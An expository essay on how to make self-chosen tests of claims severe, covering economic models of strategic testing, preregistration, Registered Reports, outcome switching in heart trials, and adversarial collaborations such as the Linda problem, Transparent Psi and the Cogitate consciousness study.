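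The judge has to know which investigation the prosecutor chose, because an incriminating result isn't evidence of guilt if the investigation would have incriminated everybody. Reporting matters too, but in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model the law need not compel it. They show that outcomes stay the same if the prosecutor can withhold results but not forge them, because a judge who knows the design can treat silence as bad news. They cite medical trials as a real case that comes close to the model. Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if its organisers publicly registered it before enrolling anyone. A self-chosen test can therefore inform others while serving its author, if the design and all the results are public.

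Their prosecutor also starts out knowing no more than the judge, but a developer that has run pilot studies may have a good idea which tests its model will pass. Choosing a test with that knowledge is closer to choosing one condition out of ten.

### Making weak claims expensive to test

A regulator has more power than a reader because it can refuse approval. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), Aleksey Tetenov considers a company that knows whether its drug works and a regulator that does not. A trial costs the company c, and approval is worth b even if the drug is useless. If a useless drug would pass the regulator's statistical test with probability A, a company that knows its drug is useless expects to gain A × b − c by running the trial. The regulator can therefore deter all such companies by keeping A below c/b.

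With a trial that costs $50 million and an approval worth $1 billion, the limit is 5%. If approval were worth $5 billion, a 5% test would give the maker of a placebo an expected profit of $200 million from running the trial. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) criticises the usual approval rule because its fixed threshold does not depend on what the company stands to gain. In *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016), Tetenov estimates the limit at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually precedes approval. By that estimate, the conventional 5% is stricter than deterrence requires for the average drug.

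However, a strict threshold can also keep effective drugs from being tested, especially when expected sales are small. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) shows this for companies that choose the size of their own trials. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) proposes that the regulator offer several tests at different costs, so that a company's choice reveals how confident it is.

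Tetenov's deterrent depends on the trial being expensive. If testing a product costs $1 million and releasing it is worth $1 billion, the test deters bad products only if it passes them no more than 0.1% of the time, which few tests could achieve. The same reasoning applies to claimants who try many conditions. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus find in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that corrections for multiple hypotheses are appropriate to the extent that research costs don't rise with the number of hypotheses. In their model, ten separate trials, each paid for in full, would need no correction, but ten analyses of the same data would, because the last nine cost almost nothing.

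Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, also consider when a company stops collecting evidence. Their company pays for evidence as it collects it and shows the results to the regulator. If it can make one take-it-or-leave-it application, it stops as soon as the regulator is barely convinced, much as the prosecutor does. If the regulator can keep asking for more evidence, the standard for approval rises. But the company then abandons research sooner when early results are bad, because approval is more expensive to reach. The regulator does better by committing to a standard in advance, and the best such standard is more lenient than the one it would set without commitment. The leniency keeps the company researching for longer, and both sides gain.

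Drug regulation in the United States developed roughly as follows. Companies at first decided for themselves when to sell a drug. In 1938, after an elixir containing a toxic solvent killed some 106 people, Congress required companies to submit safety data. The regulator gradually gained the power to ask for more. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, Congress strengthened control over drugs still under study.

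If research were free and instant, Henry and Ottaviani's committed regulator would make no mistakes, while a company in control would get too many harmful drugs approved. When research is costly or delay does harm, the ranking largely reverses, and company control can be better for society as a whole. That conclusion counts the company's profits as a social benefit, so someone who cares mainly about patients need not accept it. The company could observe its results in private and disclose them later without changing the outcome, but only if the regulator can see how long the research lasted. Otherwise the regulator can't tell how much evidence the company has left out.

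### Plans as an answer to conflicting interests

Economists call a preregistered plan for analysing data a pre-analysis plan. In *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans*, Kasy and Spiess (2024) point out that a rational researcher working alone wouldn't need one, because they would have no reason to mislead themselves. Plans become useful when the researcher wants a positive result and the reader wants a correct one. In their model, the researcher can hide results but can't falsify them, and the reader doesn't know which results exist.

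In one example, up to ten experimental sites each estimate the same effect, and each site has between a 50% and a 90% chance of producing data. If the reader takes the reported results at face value, the researcher reports only the favourable ones, and a useless treatment looks effective almost half the time instead of 5% of the time. If the reader instead requires results from all ten sites, even an effective treatment passes less than 5% of the time, because all ten rarely produce data.

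A plan solves the problem. Before seeing any results, the researcher lists the sites that will have data. The reader applies a 5% test to the listed sites and rejects the claim if any of them is missing from the report. The error rate is then exactly 5%, and the test detects real effects far more often than the best rule without a plan.

A good argument for letting researchers write their own tests is that they know which sites will produce data and the reader doesn't, so a test chosen by the reader would waste that knowledge. In Kasy and Spiess's solution, the researcher picks the test, but the reader limits how often it may pass a false claim and assumes the worst about anything the researcher doesn't report.

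Assuming the worst is harsh when a study runs into unforeseen problems. *“Post” Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) notes that researchers can't work out and write down the best response to every contingency. It mentions one project that registered ten additional plans, totalling 368 pages, to explore new outcomes in follow-up papers. A reader who treated every departure from a plan as a failure would have penalised the laboratory trial of novices for its easier pipetting milestone.

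### Where real claimants differ

Real research violates other assumptions too. Some scientists falsify data, which Kasy and Spiess's model rules out. Tetenov's regulator needs to know what a trial costs and what approval is worth to the company, and companies have reasons to keep both figures private. The regulator must also be able to commit to its standard, even when a popular product narrowly fails. Many claims have no such checker. If a developer decides for itself whether to release a model, an outside reader who finds the test too easy can doubt the result but can't stop the release.

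The models also tend to assume that claimants know whether their own claims are true. Tetenov's rule deters a company that knows its drug is useless, but a company that wrongly believes its drug works will expect to pass, so it will pay for the trial. Researchers usually believe their own claims, so the second case is probably more common. The cost of the test doesn't deter these claimants, and the checker has to rely on the test itself to expose the mistake.

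## Preregistration and Registered Reports

Researchers who honestly believe a claim can still change its test along the way without noticing. The most common protection against this is preregistration, which fixes the test before the researchers see the data. A Registered Report also gives outsiders a chance to change the test or reject it.

### How preregistration works

A good plan states the hypothesis, the measures, the number of participants, the rules for excluding people, the procedure and the statistical analysis. A registry, such as the Open Science Framework or ClinicalTrials.gov, keeps a dated, read-only copy. The researchers then collect the data, run the planned analysis and publish an article that links to the plan. They should label any other analyses as exploratory. A reader can compare the two documents to see what changed.

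Researchers can preregister a plan without anyone approving it. The journal *Psychological Science* began awarding a badge to preregistered articles in 2015 but did not review their plans (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021, *Comparing dream to reality*).

In the earlier example of ten conditions, registering one and keeping to it would have raised the likelihood ratio of a pass from about 2.5 to 19. But the plan has to be precise. "We will compare the groups' memory" leaves researchers free to choose which memory test to use and whose scores to leave out. One team in Claesen and colleagues' sample had a much more exact plan, which was to stop recruiting once it had complete data from 80 children who had passed a particular check. Ideally, according to the psychologist Daniël Lakens and colleagues, researchers would register computer code that analyses the data and evaluates the result automatically.

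The registration date proves that the plan existed by that day, but not that the researchers hadn't already looked at the data. Pick, Takola and colleagues point out in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology* that someone could register a plan after running the analysis. They add that this would take deliberate misconduct, whereas people can try several analyses and report the best one without thinking of it as cheating.

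### How a Registered Report works

For a Registered Report, researchers send a journal their introduction and methods before they collect or analyse the data. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the method can answer it, and they can ask for a larger sample, a better measure or a different analysis. If the editor is satisfied, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the article whatever the results, provided the researchers follow their plan.

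The authors then run the study and submit the full article for a second review, where the reviewers can't reject it for having dull results. According to TU Delft's *Registered Reports Guidelines*, the reviewers check that the hypotheses haven't changed, that the authors followed the registered procedure and that any added analyses are sound. They also check whether the data could test the hypothesis at all, using quality checks and positive controls agreed in advance. (A positive control is a comparison that should show an effect if the experiment is working.) This last check matters most when the claim, like Amazon's, is that there is no difference.

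| | Preregistration | Registered Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test | The claimant | The claimant, with changes after review |
| Who can turn down a weak test in advance | Nobody | The journal's editor and reviewers |
| Who runs the test | The claimant | The claimant |
| Who compares the article with the plan | Any reader willing to do it | The reviewers, and then any reader |
| What happens to an unwelcome result | The claimant may leave it unpublished | The journal has promised to publish it |

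By 2021, 295 journals offered Registered Reports, most of them in neuroscience and the social and behavioural sciences, according to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). The Center is a nonprofit that promotes the format and runs the Open Science Framework.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine adopted registration earlier than psychology, and the best-known evidence for it comes from large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 such trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards.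 All of the later trials had been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

Registration required the later researchers to name their main outcome in advance. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers could have chosen their main outcome after seeing the results, almost half of these trials might have reported a success, close to the earlier rate of 57%.

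In this sample, the split between unregistered and registered trials falls exactly at the year 2000, so anything else that changed around then could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Sponsorship also seems an unlikely cause, because companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials and would presumably have preferred positive results. Improvements in ordinary care are harder to rule out, because a new drug has less to add when patients are already doing well. The NHLBI also became more closely involved in designing and running the trials.

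The later trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list also measured different kinds of outcome, but that can't be the main reason fewer of them succeeded. Roughly 16 of the 30 earlier trials, but only about 4 of the later ones, measured something short of illness or death, such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery. Such measures are often easier to improve. But success also fell among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, from about 7 of 14 before 2000 to 1 of 21 afterwards.

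Twelve of the later 25 trials first received funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so some of them probably registered when they were well under way. They still named an outcome before publishing, but this is a weaker commitment than the word "preregistration" suggests. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. It probably contributed, because 12 trials had a success elsewhere in their data, but we can't tell how much from the figures.

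### Switched outcomes

Registering an outcome restrains researchers only if somebody notices when they report a different one. In late 2015 a team at Oxford checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, 67 in all, against the protocol or registry entry written before the trial started (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). The researchers running the trials had correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their planned secondary outcomes. They had also added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new, an average of more than five per trial.

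The team judged that 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction. A single missing secondary outcome was enough to require one, so the figure sounds worse than it is. The *New England Journal of Medicine* correctly reported 27 of 28 main outcomes, yet 20 of its 22 trials needed a correction. Across all five journals, 13 trials left out at least one planned main outcome. The team didn't examine whether the changes made the treatments look better, but a 2015 review that Goldacre and colleagues cite gives some idea. Across 27 earlier studies, a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a main outcome. In the eight studies that looked at the direction of the changes, switching favoured significant results in half of the trials.

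The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that planned outcomes are sometimes badly chosen, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". They were right about the outcomes, but CONSORT, the reporting guidelines that the team applied, already allows researchers to change an outcome if they declare and explain the change. The researchers had declared only about 14% of the new outcomes. The *New England Journal* answered that interested readers could compare the article with the registry themselves, which had taken Goldacre's trained team between one and seven hours per trial.

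For one trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, spread across two registries and a protocol. A researcher with three sets to choose from could match almost any result to one of them.

### Registration with and without a detailed plan

Economists can register a trial without saying how they will analyse it. The American Economic Association's registry requires only basic information, and about half of those who register in advance attach a pre-analysis plan. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) used this difference to separate the effect of preregistration from that of the plan. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles reporting randomised trials in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. Of these articles, 83 were preregistered, and 44 of those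 had a plan.

Their method looks for traces of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant. A result is significant at the 5% level when the estimate is at least 1.96 times its standard error. That threshold is only a convention, so results should be about as common just above it as just below it. If researchers nudge their results over the threshold, or journals reject those that narrowly miss it, there will be too many just above and too few just below.

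Brodeur and colleagues found such a bump, though it was fairly small. It was no smaller in the preregistered articles as a group, but those with an analysis plan showed less evidence of p-hacking and of selective publication around the 5% line. There was also less p-hacking in studies where the researchers discussed in advance how large a sample they needed.

Economists who write detailed plans may simply be more careful, so the plans could be a sign of good research rather than its cause. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the pattern might not survive if journals made plans compulsory, because reluctant authors could write useless ones. The method also misses anyone who pushes a result far past 1.96. Articles counted as preregistered if the authors registered before the trial ended, and only 29 met the stricter rule of registration before it started.

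Their own study shows how hard it can be to prove that a plan was registered before any analysis. They registered theirs after collecting the test results but before working out which articles were preregistered. Since they couldn't prove that they hadn't already run analyses, they tell readers to treat the study as exploratory.

The evidence from other fields is also mixed. Brodeur and colleagues cite an unpublished study of medical journals by Fang and Humphreys, who found no change in the results near the cut-offs after registration became compulsory. They also cite a study by Oostrom, who found that the requirement reduced the advantage that drug trials give to their sponsors' products. In psychology, Pick and colleagues found only one comparison that looked at preregistration separately from Registered Reports. In that study, van den Akker and colleagues found no difference in how often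 preregistered and other studies got positive results.

### How often researchers depart from their plans

One reason for these weak results is that researchers often don't do what they registered. Claesen and colleagues examined the 38 plans behind the first articles to earn the *Psychological Science* badge. They excluded 4 plans because the final version was unclear and 7 because they lacked basic details such as the analysis or the sample size. Of the remaining 27 studies, 2 followed their plan completely and 1 disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one change that the article did not fully disclose.

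Many of the changes were harmless. One team had planned to recruit 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake, and disclosed the error. But 12 of the 27 studies had undisclosed changes to the rules for excluding participants, and 13 had undisclosed changes to the statistical analysis. Changes of these kinds can most easily turn a failed test into a passed one. When Claesen and colleagues contacted the authors, some said reviewers had asked for the changes, and others said they had thought the details too trivial to mention. Claesen and colleagues stress that they found no evidence of deliberate manipulation. They also gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, so a team with a less detailed plan could appear to have followed it more closely.

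Preregistration was still new to psychology then, but later studies have found much the same. Peter Clayson's team found 385 preregistered studies of the brain's electrical activity, including some Registered Reports, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. Only 92 had led to a published paper, and 15 of those papers fully matched their registration. Some of the other 293 studies were probably still in progress, but registering a study doesn't oblige anyone to publish it. A claimant who registers ten studies and publishes only the one that passed has the same advantage as one who tries ten conditions in a single study, unless a reader searches the registry for the rest.

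Rubin gathered deviation rates from psychology, neuroscience, cancer research, gambling research and clinical trials. On average, about three quarters of the preregistered studies departed from their plans at least once. Among 20 gambling studies, 65% had undisclosed changes.

### What happens when journals review the plan first

The evidence for Registered Reports is stronger. In a 2021 comparison by Scheel and colleagues, the hypothesis being tested was supported in 96% of ordinary psychology articles but only 44% of Registered Reports. Allen and Mehler had earlier found that about half of the results in Registered Reports were positive, compared with an estimated 80–95% elsewhere.

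The obvious rival explanation is that researchers choose different hypotheses for the two formats. A researcher who expects a clear success may not bother with a slow extra round of review, while one who suspects that a famous finding is wrong has good reason to want guaranteed publication. Registered Reports would then contain more false hypotheses and produce fewer positive results even if everyone analysed their data honestly.

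A little arithmetic shows how far this explanation can go. If a share *t* of the hypotheses is true, a study detects a true effect with probability *w* (its power), and it mistakes a false one for true 5% of the time, then

share of positive results = *t* × *w* + (1 − *t*) × 0.05

With 90% power, we would expect the 44% positive results in Registered Reports if about 46% of the hypotheses were true. But no share of true hypotheses could explain the 96% in ordinary articles, because even if every hypothesis were true, only 90% of the studies would detect the effect. If 80% were true, which is a generous assumption, honest and complete reporting would give 73% positive results. The choice of hypotheses would then account for 29 points of the 52-point gap, and the other 23 would have to come from flexible analysis or unpublished failures.

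Effect sizes show a similar pattern, but the difference between the two formats is less clear. *Preregistration in practice* cites a comparison by Schäfer and Schwarz in which the median effect was 0.16 in preregistered psychology articles (including Registered Reports) and 0.36 in the others. The average was 0.18 in Registered Reports and 0.22 in articles with ordinary preregistration. Ordinary preregistration did nearly as well on this measure, which is hard to reconcile with van den Akker's result. Researchers who preregister may study smaller effects, so neither comparison is conclusive.

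Fewer positive results would not be an improvement if the studies were also worse. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues compared the quality of Registered Reports and ordinary articles by asking 353 researchers to review 29 of the former and 57 of the latter. Half of the ordinary articles had the same lead authors as the Registered Reports, and the rest were on similar topics in the same journals. Each reviewer rated one article of each kind, scoring the introduction and methods of the article's last study before seeing the results. The Registered Reports did better on average on all 19 criteria, with a substantial gap for the rigour of the methods and analysis and a slight one for the novelty of the question.

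Comparing papers by the same lead authors helps rule out that Registered Reports merely attract better scientists, but a scientist may still save the best-planned project for the stricter format. The Center for Open Science, where Soderberg and some of the co-authors worked, says that the study was observational and that a randomised trial would be more convincing. The ratings are also opinions about quality, and a study that reviewers rate highly can still be wrong. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (SIPS, 2026), a review presented at a psychology conference, still describes the evidence as limited. Some journals are now running randomised trials of a related policy for revised articles as part of *The Registered Revisions Project* (Center for Open Science).

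Scheel (2020) argues in *Registered Reports* that a hypothesis upheld in this format has survived a process that was "highly potent at finding any flaws with it". This is fair if the reviewers did their job. If 46% of hypotheses are true, power is 90% and false claims pass 5% of the time, about 94% of the claims that pass will be true. If authors could search through ten conditions, as in the earlier example, and false claims passed 40% of the time, only about 68% of the claims that pass would be true.

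### Whether a plan that can change is worth having

Lakens argues that preregistration is useful because it lets other people judge how severe a test was. Without a plan, they can't tell how many chances the claim had to pass. Rubin agrees when the plan is precise and researchers treat it as fixed. But hardly anyone treats plans that way, and leading advocates advise against it, with the slogan that preregistration is "a plan, not a prison".

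Suppose a team registers Student's t-test, a standard way of comparing two averages, which assumes that scores in both groups are equally spread out. The scores turn out to be much more spread out in one group, so the team switches to Welch's t-test, which doesn't need that assumption. Any statistician would approve of the switch, but Rubin objects that severity in Mayo's sense depends on what the procedure would do over many repetitions with different data. In some repetitions the team would use Student's test, in some it would use Welch's, and in others it would use another test because of a problem nobody has foreseen. With *k* independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. Nobody knows *k*, so nobody can calculate the chance, and Rubin concludes that the severity is as unknown as it would be without registration. The argument also applies to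 a team that followed its plan exactly but would have changed it if the data had looked different.

Lakens thinks colleagues can still judge a deviation from the preregistered plan by asking which other analyses the team could have defended and whether those lead to the same conclusion. Rubin replies that this check covers only the data the team happened to get.

Rubin's objection seems too strong. The formula applies to a team that runs all *k* tests and counts a success on any of them. A team that looks at the spread of the scores and then runs one suitable test gets only one chance in each repetition. If each test has a 5% error rate in the cases where the team uses it, the overall error rate is also 5%, however many tests are on the list. The rate rises when the *result* influences the choice, for example when a team notices unequal spread only after Student's test has failed. Readers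 often can't be sure whether this happened, so Rubin is right that they can't calculate an exact figure. But a dated plan lets them see that there was a change and ask who made it and what that person knew, as with the easier pipetting task in the laboratory trial of novices.

Rubin points out that forbidding all changes wouldn't solve the problem either, because the team would then have to run tests it knew to be unsuitable. Rubin thinks fixed plans suit industrial quality control, where people understand the procedure well and know what each kind of error costs. Publicly committing to a plan may also make researchers less willing to listen to good criticism of it, perhaps without their noticing.

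### Weak theories and lenient tests

A different objection, from Szollosi and colleagues in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), is that registration can't repair a weak theory. A theory that stress harms memory, for example, might not specify the kind of stress, the kind of memory or the amount of harm. If a researcher registers a prediction about memory for word lists and it comes true, the credit belongs partly to the researcher's good guess, because the theory would have allowed a prediction about faces or directions just as easily. If the prediction fails, the theory survives, because it didn't specify word lists. Rubin likewise warns that a successful registered prediction can lead people to credit a theory for what was only guesswork.

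Someone who agrees with Lakens can accept this objection. Registration shows how the researchers carried out a test, and a reader still has to ask whether the theory implied the prediction. But the objection is a reason not to treat a badge as a mark of good science in general.

A preregistered test can still be too easy to pass. Suppose a company claims that its product has no effect on users' sleep. It registers a study with 20 people in each group, and the claim passes if the difference between the groups is not statistically significant at the 5% level. If the product has no effect, the claim passes 95% of the time. If the product worsens sleep by 0.4 standard deviations, the claim still passes about 77% of the time, because a study this small usually misses an effect of that size. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore about 1.2, so a reader who thought the claim 50% likely to be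 true should now think it about 55% likely. With 200 people in each group, the claim would pass only about 2% of the time if the product worsened sleep by that much. The likelihood ratio would be about 45, and the same reader should end at about 98%.

The company could describe either study in full detail, register it a year ahead and follow the plan exactly, and it would earn the same preregistration badge in both cases.

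Reviewers of a Registered Report could refuse the study with 20 people per group, or insist on a positive control, such as a group that drinks strong coffee at bedtime. They may do neither, especially if small studies are normal in their field and they share the authors' expectations. If they do object, the company can withdraw the plan and register it somewhere that doesn't review it.

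## Adversarial collaboration between rival researchers

Someone who expects a claim to fail has more reason to look for weaknesses in its test than a journal reviewer who shares the authors' expectations. In an adversarial collaboration, that person helps write the test, and both sides put their names to the results.

### How the procedure works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew up a protocol for such studies. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman revised it after trying it, and published the revised version in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). They called the method new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already done something similar.

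Under the protocol, a researcher who is tempted to attack a rival's work considers proposing a joint study instead. If the disagreement is deep, the two ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter. The arbiter settles arguments about the design, and collects and controls the data. Before the study starts, each rival names results that would change their mind at least a little, and says how they would interpret an unexpected result. The arbiter records these statements so that neither rival can later remember them differently.

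The rivals also accept in advance that the first study won't settle the matter, and each may then propose one more experiment. They publish one joint article. If they still disagree, each writes a separate discussion of a length fixed beforehand. If one of them stops cooperating, the arbiter can publish with the other.

### Why an opponent makes the test more severe

Mudrik (2025) describes an analysis of consciousness experiments which found that the choice of methods alone predicted which theory an experiment would support.

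A rival has a reason to refuse methods that favour the claimant. A false claim passes the lenient test described earlier 80% of the time and the strict test 5% of the time, so a rival who thinks the claim is false will insist on the strict one. The claimant's agreement matters too, because a rival working alone could write a test that even a true claim would usually fail.

The rival also estimates how probable the result would be if the claim were false, which claimants seldom do. Suppose the claimant gives a result a 90% chance and the rival gives it 20%. A reader who started out undecided between the two should think the claimant 82% likely to be right if the result occurs, and 11% likely if it doesn't.

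Agreeing in advance also makes it harder to use Duhem's point as an excuse. Someone who has approved the instruments, the participants and the analysis can't easily blame them for an unwelcome result.

### Linda the bank teller

Kahneman and Amos Tversky had given people a description of Linda, an outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who cared about discrimination and social justice as a student. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

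Kahneman believed people were judging how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group. Ralph Hertwig suspected some of them had misread the word "and". When someone says "we invited friends and colleagues", for example, the guests include people who are only one or the other.

To remove the ambiguity, Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and predicted that the error would vanish. Kahneman accepted the wording but predicted that the error would remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, asked separate groups of students how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a description. The result counted as the error if the average answer was higher for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers and the difference was statistically significant.

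| | Experiment 1 (designed jointly) | Experiment 2 (proposed by Hertwig) | Experiment 3 (proposed by Kahneman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students per group, on average | 108 | 96 | 40 |
| Estimate for "bank tellers" | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Estimate with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Estimate with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

In Experiment 1, the error was as large with Hertwig's wording as with a plain "and", as Kahneman had predicted. But the students had also estimated how many of the 100 people were high school teachers, and the team later suspected that such extra questions affected the answers. Hertwig proposed dropping them, and the error disappeared with "and are" but not with "and". Kahneman then proposed asking about five extra groups and having students rank all the groups first, and the error came back.

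Each rival's prediction therefore succeeded in the experiment that rival had proposed. If the rivals had worked separately, each could have honestly published a successful test, and readers would have had two contradictory articles instead of one that showed why the results differed.

Kahneman and Hertwig still read the results differently. Kahneman considered the ambiguity explanation "conclusively rejected" by Experiments 1 and 3, but called the result of Experiment 2 a complete surprise. He now proposed that people reason more carefully when they have only one item to judge. Hertwig pointed out that the extra questions had lowered the estimates for bank tellers while hardly changing those for feminist bank tellers, so a researcher could make the error appear or disappear by choosing the questions. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one of several causes, and Kahneman conceded that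 people don't always judge by resemblance.

Nearly identical tests also gave different results when different researchers ran them. Both men had expected the phrase "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement" to prevent the error. It did in an earlier experiment by Hertwig in Munich, where students estimated 125 such people out of 1,000, compared with 132 bank tellers. In Experiment 1, at Ohio State University, students made the error, estimating 34.6 such people out of 100, compared with 24.6 bank tellers. The most likely reason is that more of the Ohio students were comparing the groups with each other. About two thirds of them gave estimates that added up to 100%, compared with one third in Munich, although nobody had told them to.

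A 2021 replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues favoured Kahneman. According to FORRT's record for *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, they reproduced the error with Linda and found no support for the ambiguity explanation. They did not reproduce it with a second character, James, for whom the original results had also been inconsistent.

### Income and happiness

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income but levels off between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income*, analysed more than a million reports of how people felt at the moment they were asked. He found that each doubling of income went with the same increase in happiness, both above and below $80,000.

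The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Mellers as the third party. In *Income and Emotional Well-Being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) report that they found the levelling-off only among the least happy 20% of people. In that group, happiness stopped rising at an income of about $100,000, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. Happiness kept rising steadily among people in the middle of the range, and it rose faster above $100,000 among the happiest people.

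Both earlier studies had missed this pattern. The 2010 study used yes-or-no questions about whether people had felt certain emotions. Most people are fairly happy, so the answers couldn't distinguish the happy from the very happy and mainly detected unhappiness. Killingsworth had a finer measure but had assumed that income was related to happiness in the same way for everybody. Killingsworth and colleagues blame both mistakes on standard practices in social science.

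The agreement is impressive, but it came from reanalysing old data. Killingsworth and colleagues also state that Killingsworth alone analysed the data and that readers should not assume Deaton, who had no part in the work, endorses the conclusions. A new survey would test the explanation more severely.

### Believers and sceptics test precognition

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that people could sense the future. Participants saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. A computer chose the correct side at random only after the guess. When the picture was erotic, participants were right in 53.07% of 1,560 trials, about 48 more correct guesses than chance would give.

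Sceptics blamed flexible analysis and selective publication, but their failed replications didn't persuade believers. When one team found no effect in a preregistered study, Bem objected to the pictures it had used. The Transparent Psi Project therefore asked both sides to approve the test beforehand. Its panel had 15 people who accepted Bem's interpretation, including Bem, and 14 who rejected it (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023, *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*). After two rounds of review, the panel agreed on the procedure, the new pictures, the statistical analysis and a written conclusion for each possible outcome.

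Ten laboratories in nine countries tested 2,115 people. Participants guessed correctly in 49.89% of 37,836 erotic trials, about 40 fewer correct guesses than expected by chance. The team could declare a winner only if all four planned statistical tests agreed, and all four favoured chance. The team calculated that this result was 72 times more likely if people were guessing at random than if they could do better.

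A likelihood ratio of 72 against the effect should reduce a 50% belief in it to less than 2%. Someone who started at 99% should end at about 58%, so a firm believer could accept the whole study and still think the effect more likely than not.

The severity of the test depended on the size of the effect. If people could really guess correctly 51% of the time, fewer than one such study in a thousand would have wrongly favoured chance, but at a true rate of 50.2%, more than half would have. In *Why I'm not participating in the Transparent Psi Project*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2017) declined to join the panel because he thought that "all the preregistration in the world" couldn't fix small effects and poor measurement. The project's own calculations support this for effects below about half a percentage point.

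Some parapsychologists think that a sceptical experimenter can suppress the effect, so the team also measured how strongly the experimenters believed in the paranormal. Participants did no better with believers. This comparison is less exact than the main result. Experimenters' scores ran from 0 to 23 on a 36-point scale, and the margin of error allows for a difference of roughly two percentage points in participants' results between the lowest and highest of those scores. The leader of the laboratory in Padova scored 23, but most of the others were firm sceptics.

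James Kennedy, an outside auditor, later found several departures from the agreed plan that the article had not properly disclosed. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) accepted in a published *Correction* that an outside service should have tracked every change to the experiment's software but had recorded only its starting state. They had also described their computing auditor as independent, although he had written papers with the leader of the Padova laboratory. They had looked for months for someone with no such ties but couldn't afford anyone they found. Neither fault is likely to have produced a chance-level result, but if the study had favoured precognition, sceptics would have had good reason to object to both.

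### Two theories of consciousness

The largest of these collaborations concerned how the brain produces conscious experience. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find the right kind of network mainly at the back of the brain.

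Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory worked with neutral researchers in the Cogitate Consortium. They agreed on the predictions, the rules for passing and failing, and the meaning of each outcome, and published the protocol (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*) before the final results. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

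The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letters, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned the blood flow in some participants' brains and recorded the magnetic fields around the heads of others. In 34 epilepsy patients, they used electrodes already inside the skull. Only the neutral teams collected and analysed the data. For the scans and magnetic recordings, they adjusted their methods on a third of the data and ran the tests on the rest.

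| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person is seeing? | Mostly at the back, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex. **Held.** | In the prefrontal cortex as well. **Held** for the kind of image, but **largely failed** for the direction it faced. |
| How does the activity change over time? | It continues at the back for as long as the image is there. **Held** under the agreed rule, but not for the direction the image faced. | The prefrontal cortex responds when the image appears and again when it disappears. **Failed**, because only the first response occurred. |
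| Which areas become synchronised? | Areas at the back, for as long as the experience lasts. **Failed.** | The prefrontal cortex and areas that recognise faces or objects, briefly. **Failed** on the agreed measure, but held on an exploratory one. |

The most serious problem for workspace theory is the missing response when each image disappeared. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted pattern. Poor equipment is unlikely to explain this, since the same analysis found the pattern in 10 electrodes elsewhere and many prefrontal electrodes responded when the image appeared. The most serious problem for integrated information theory is the lack of lasting synchronisation.

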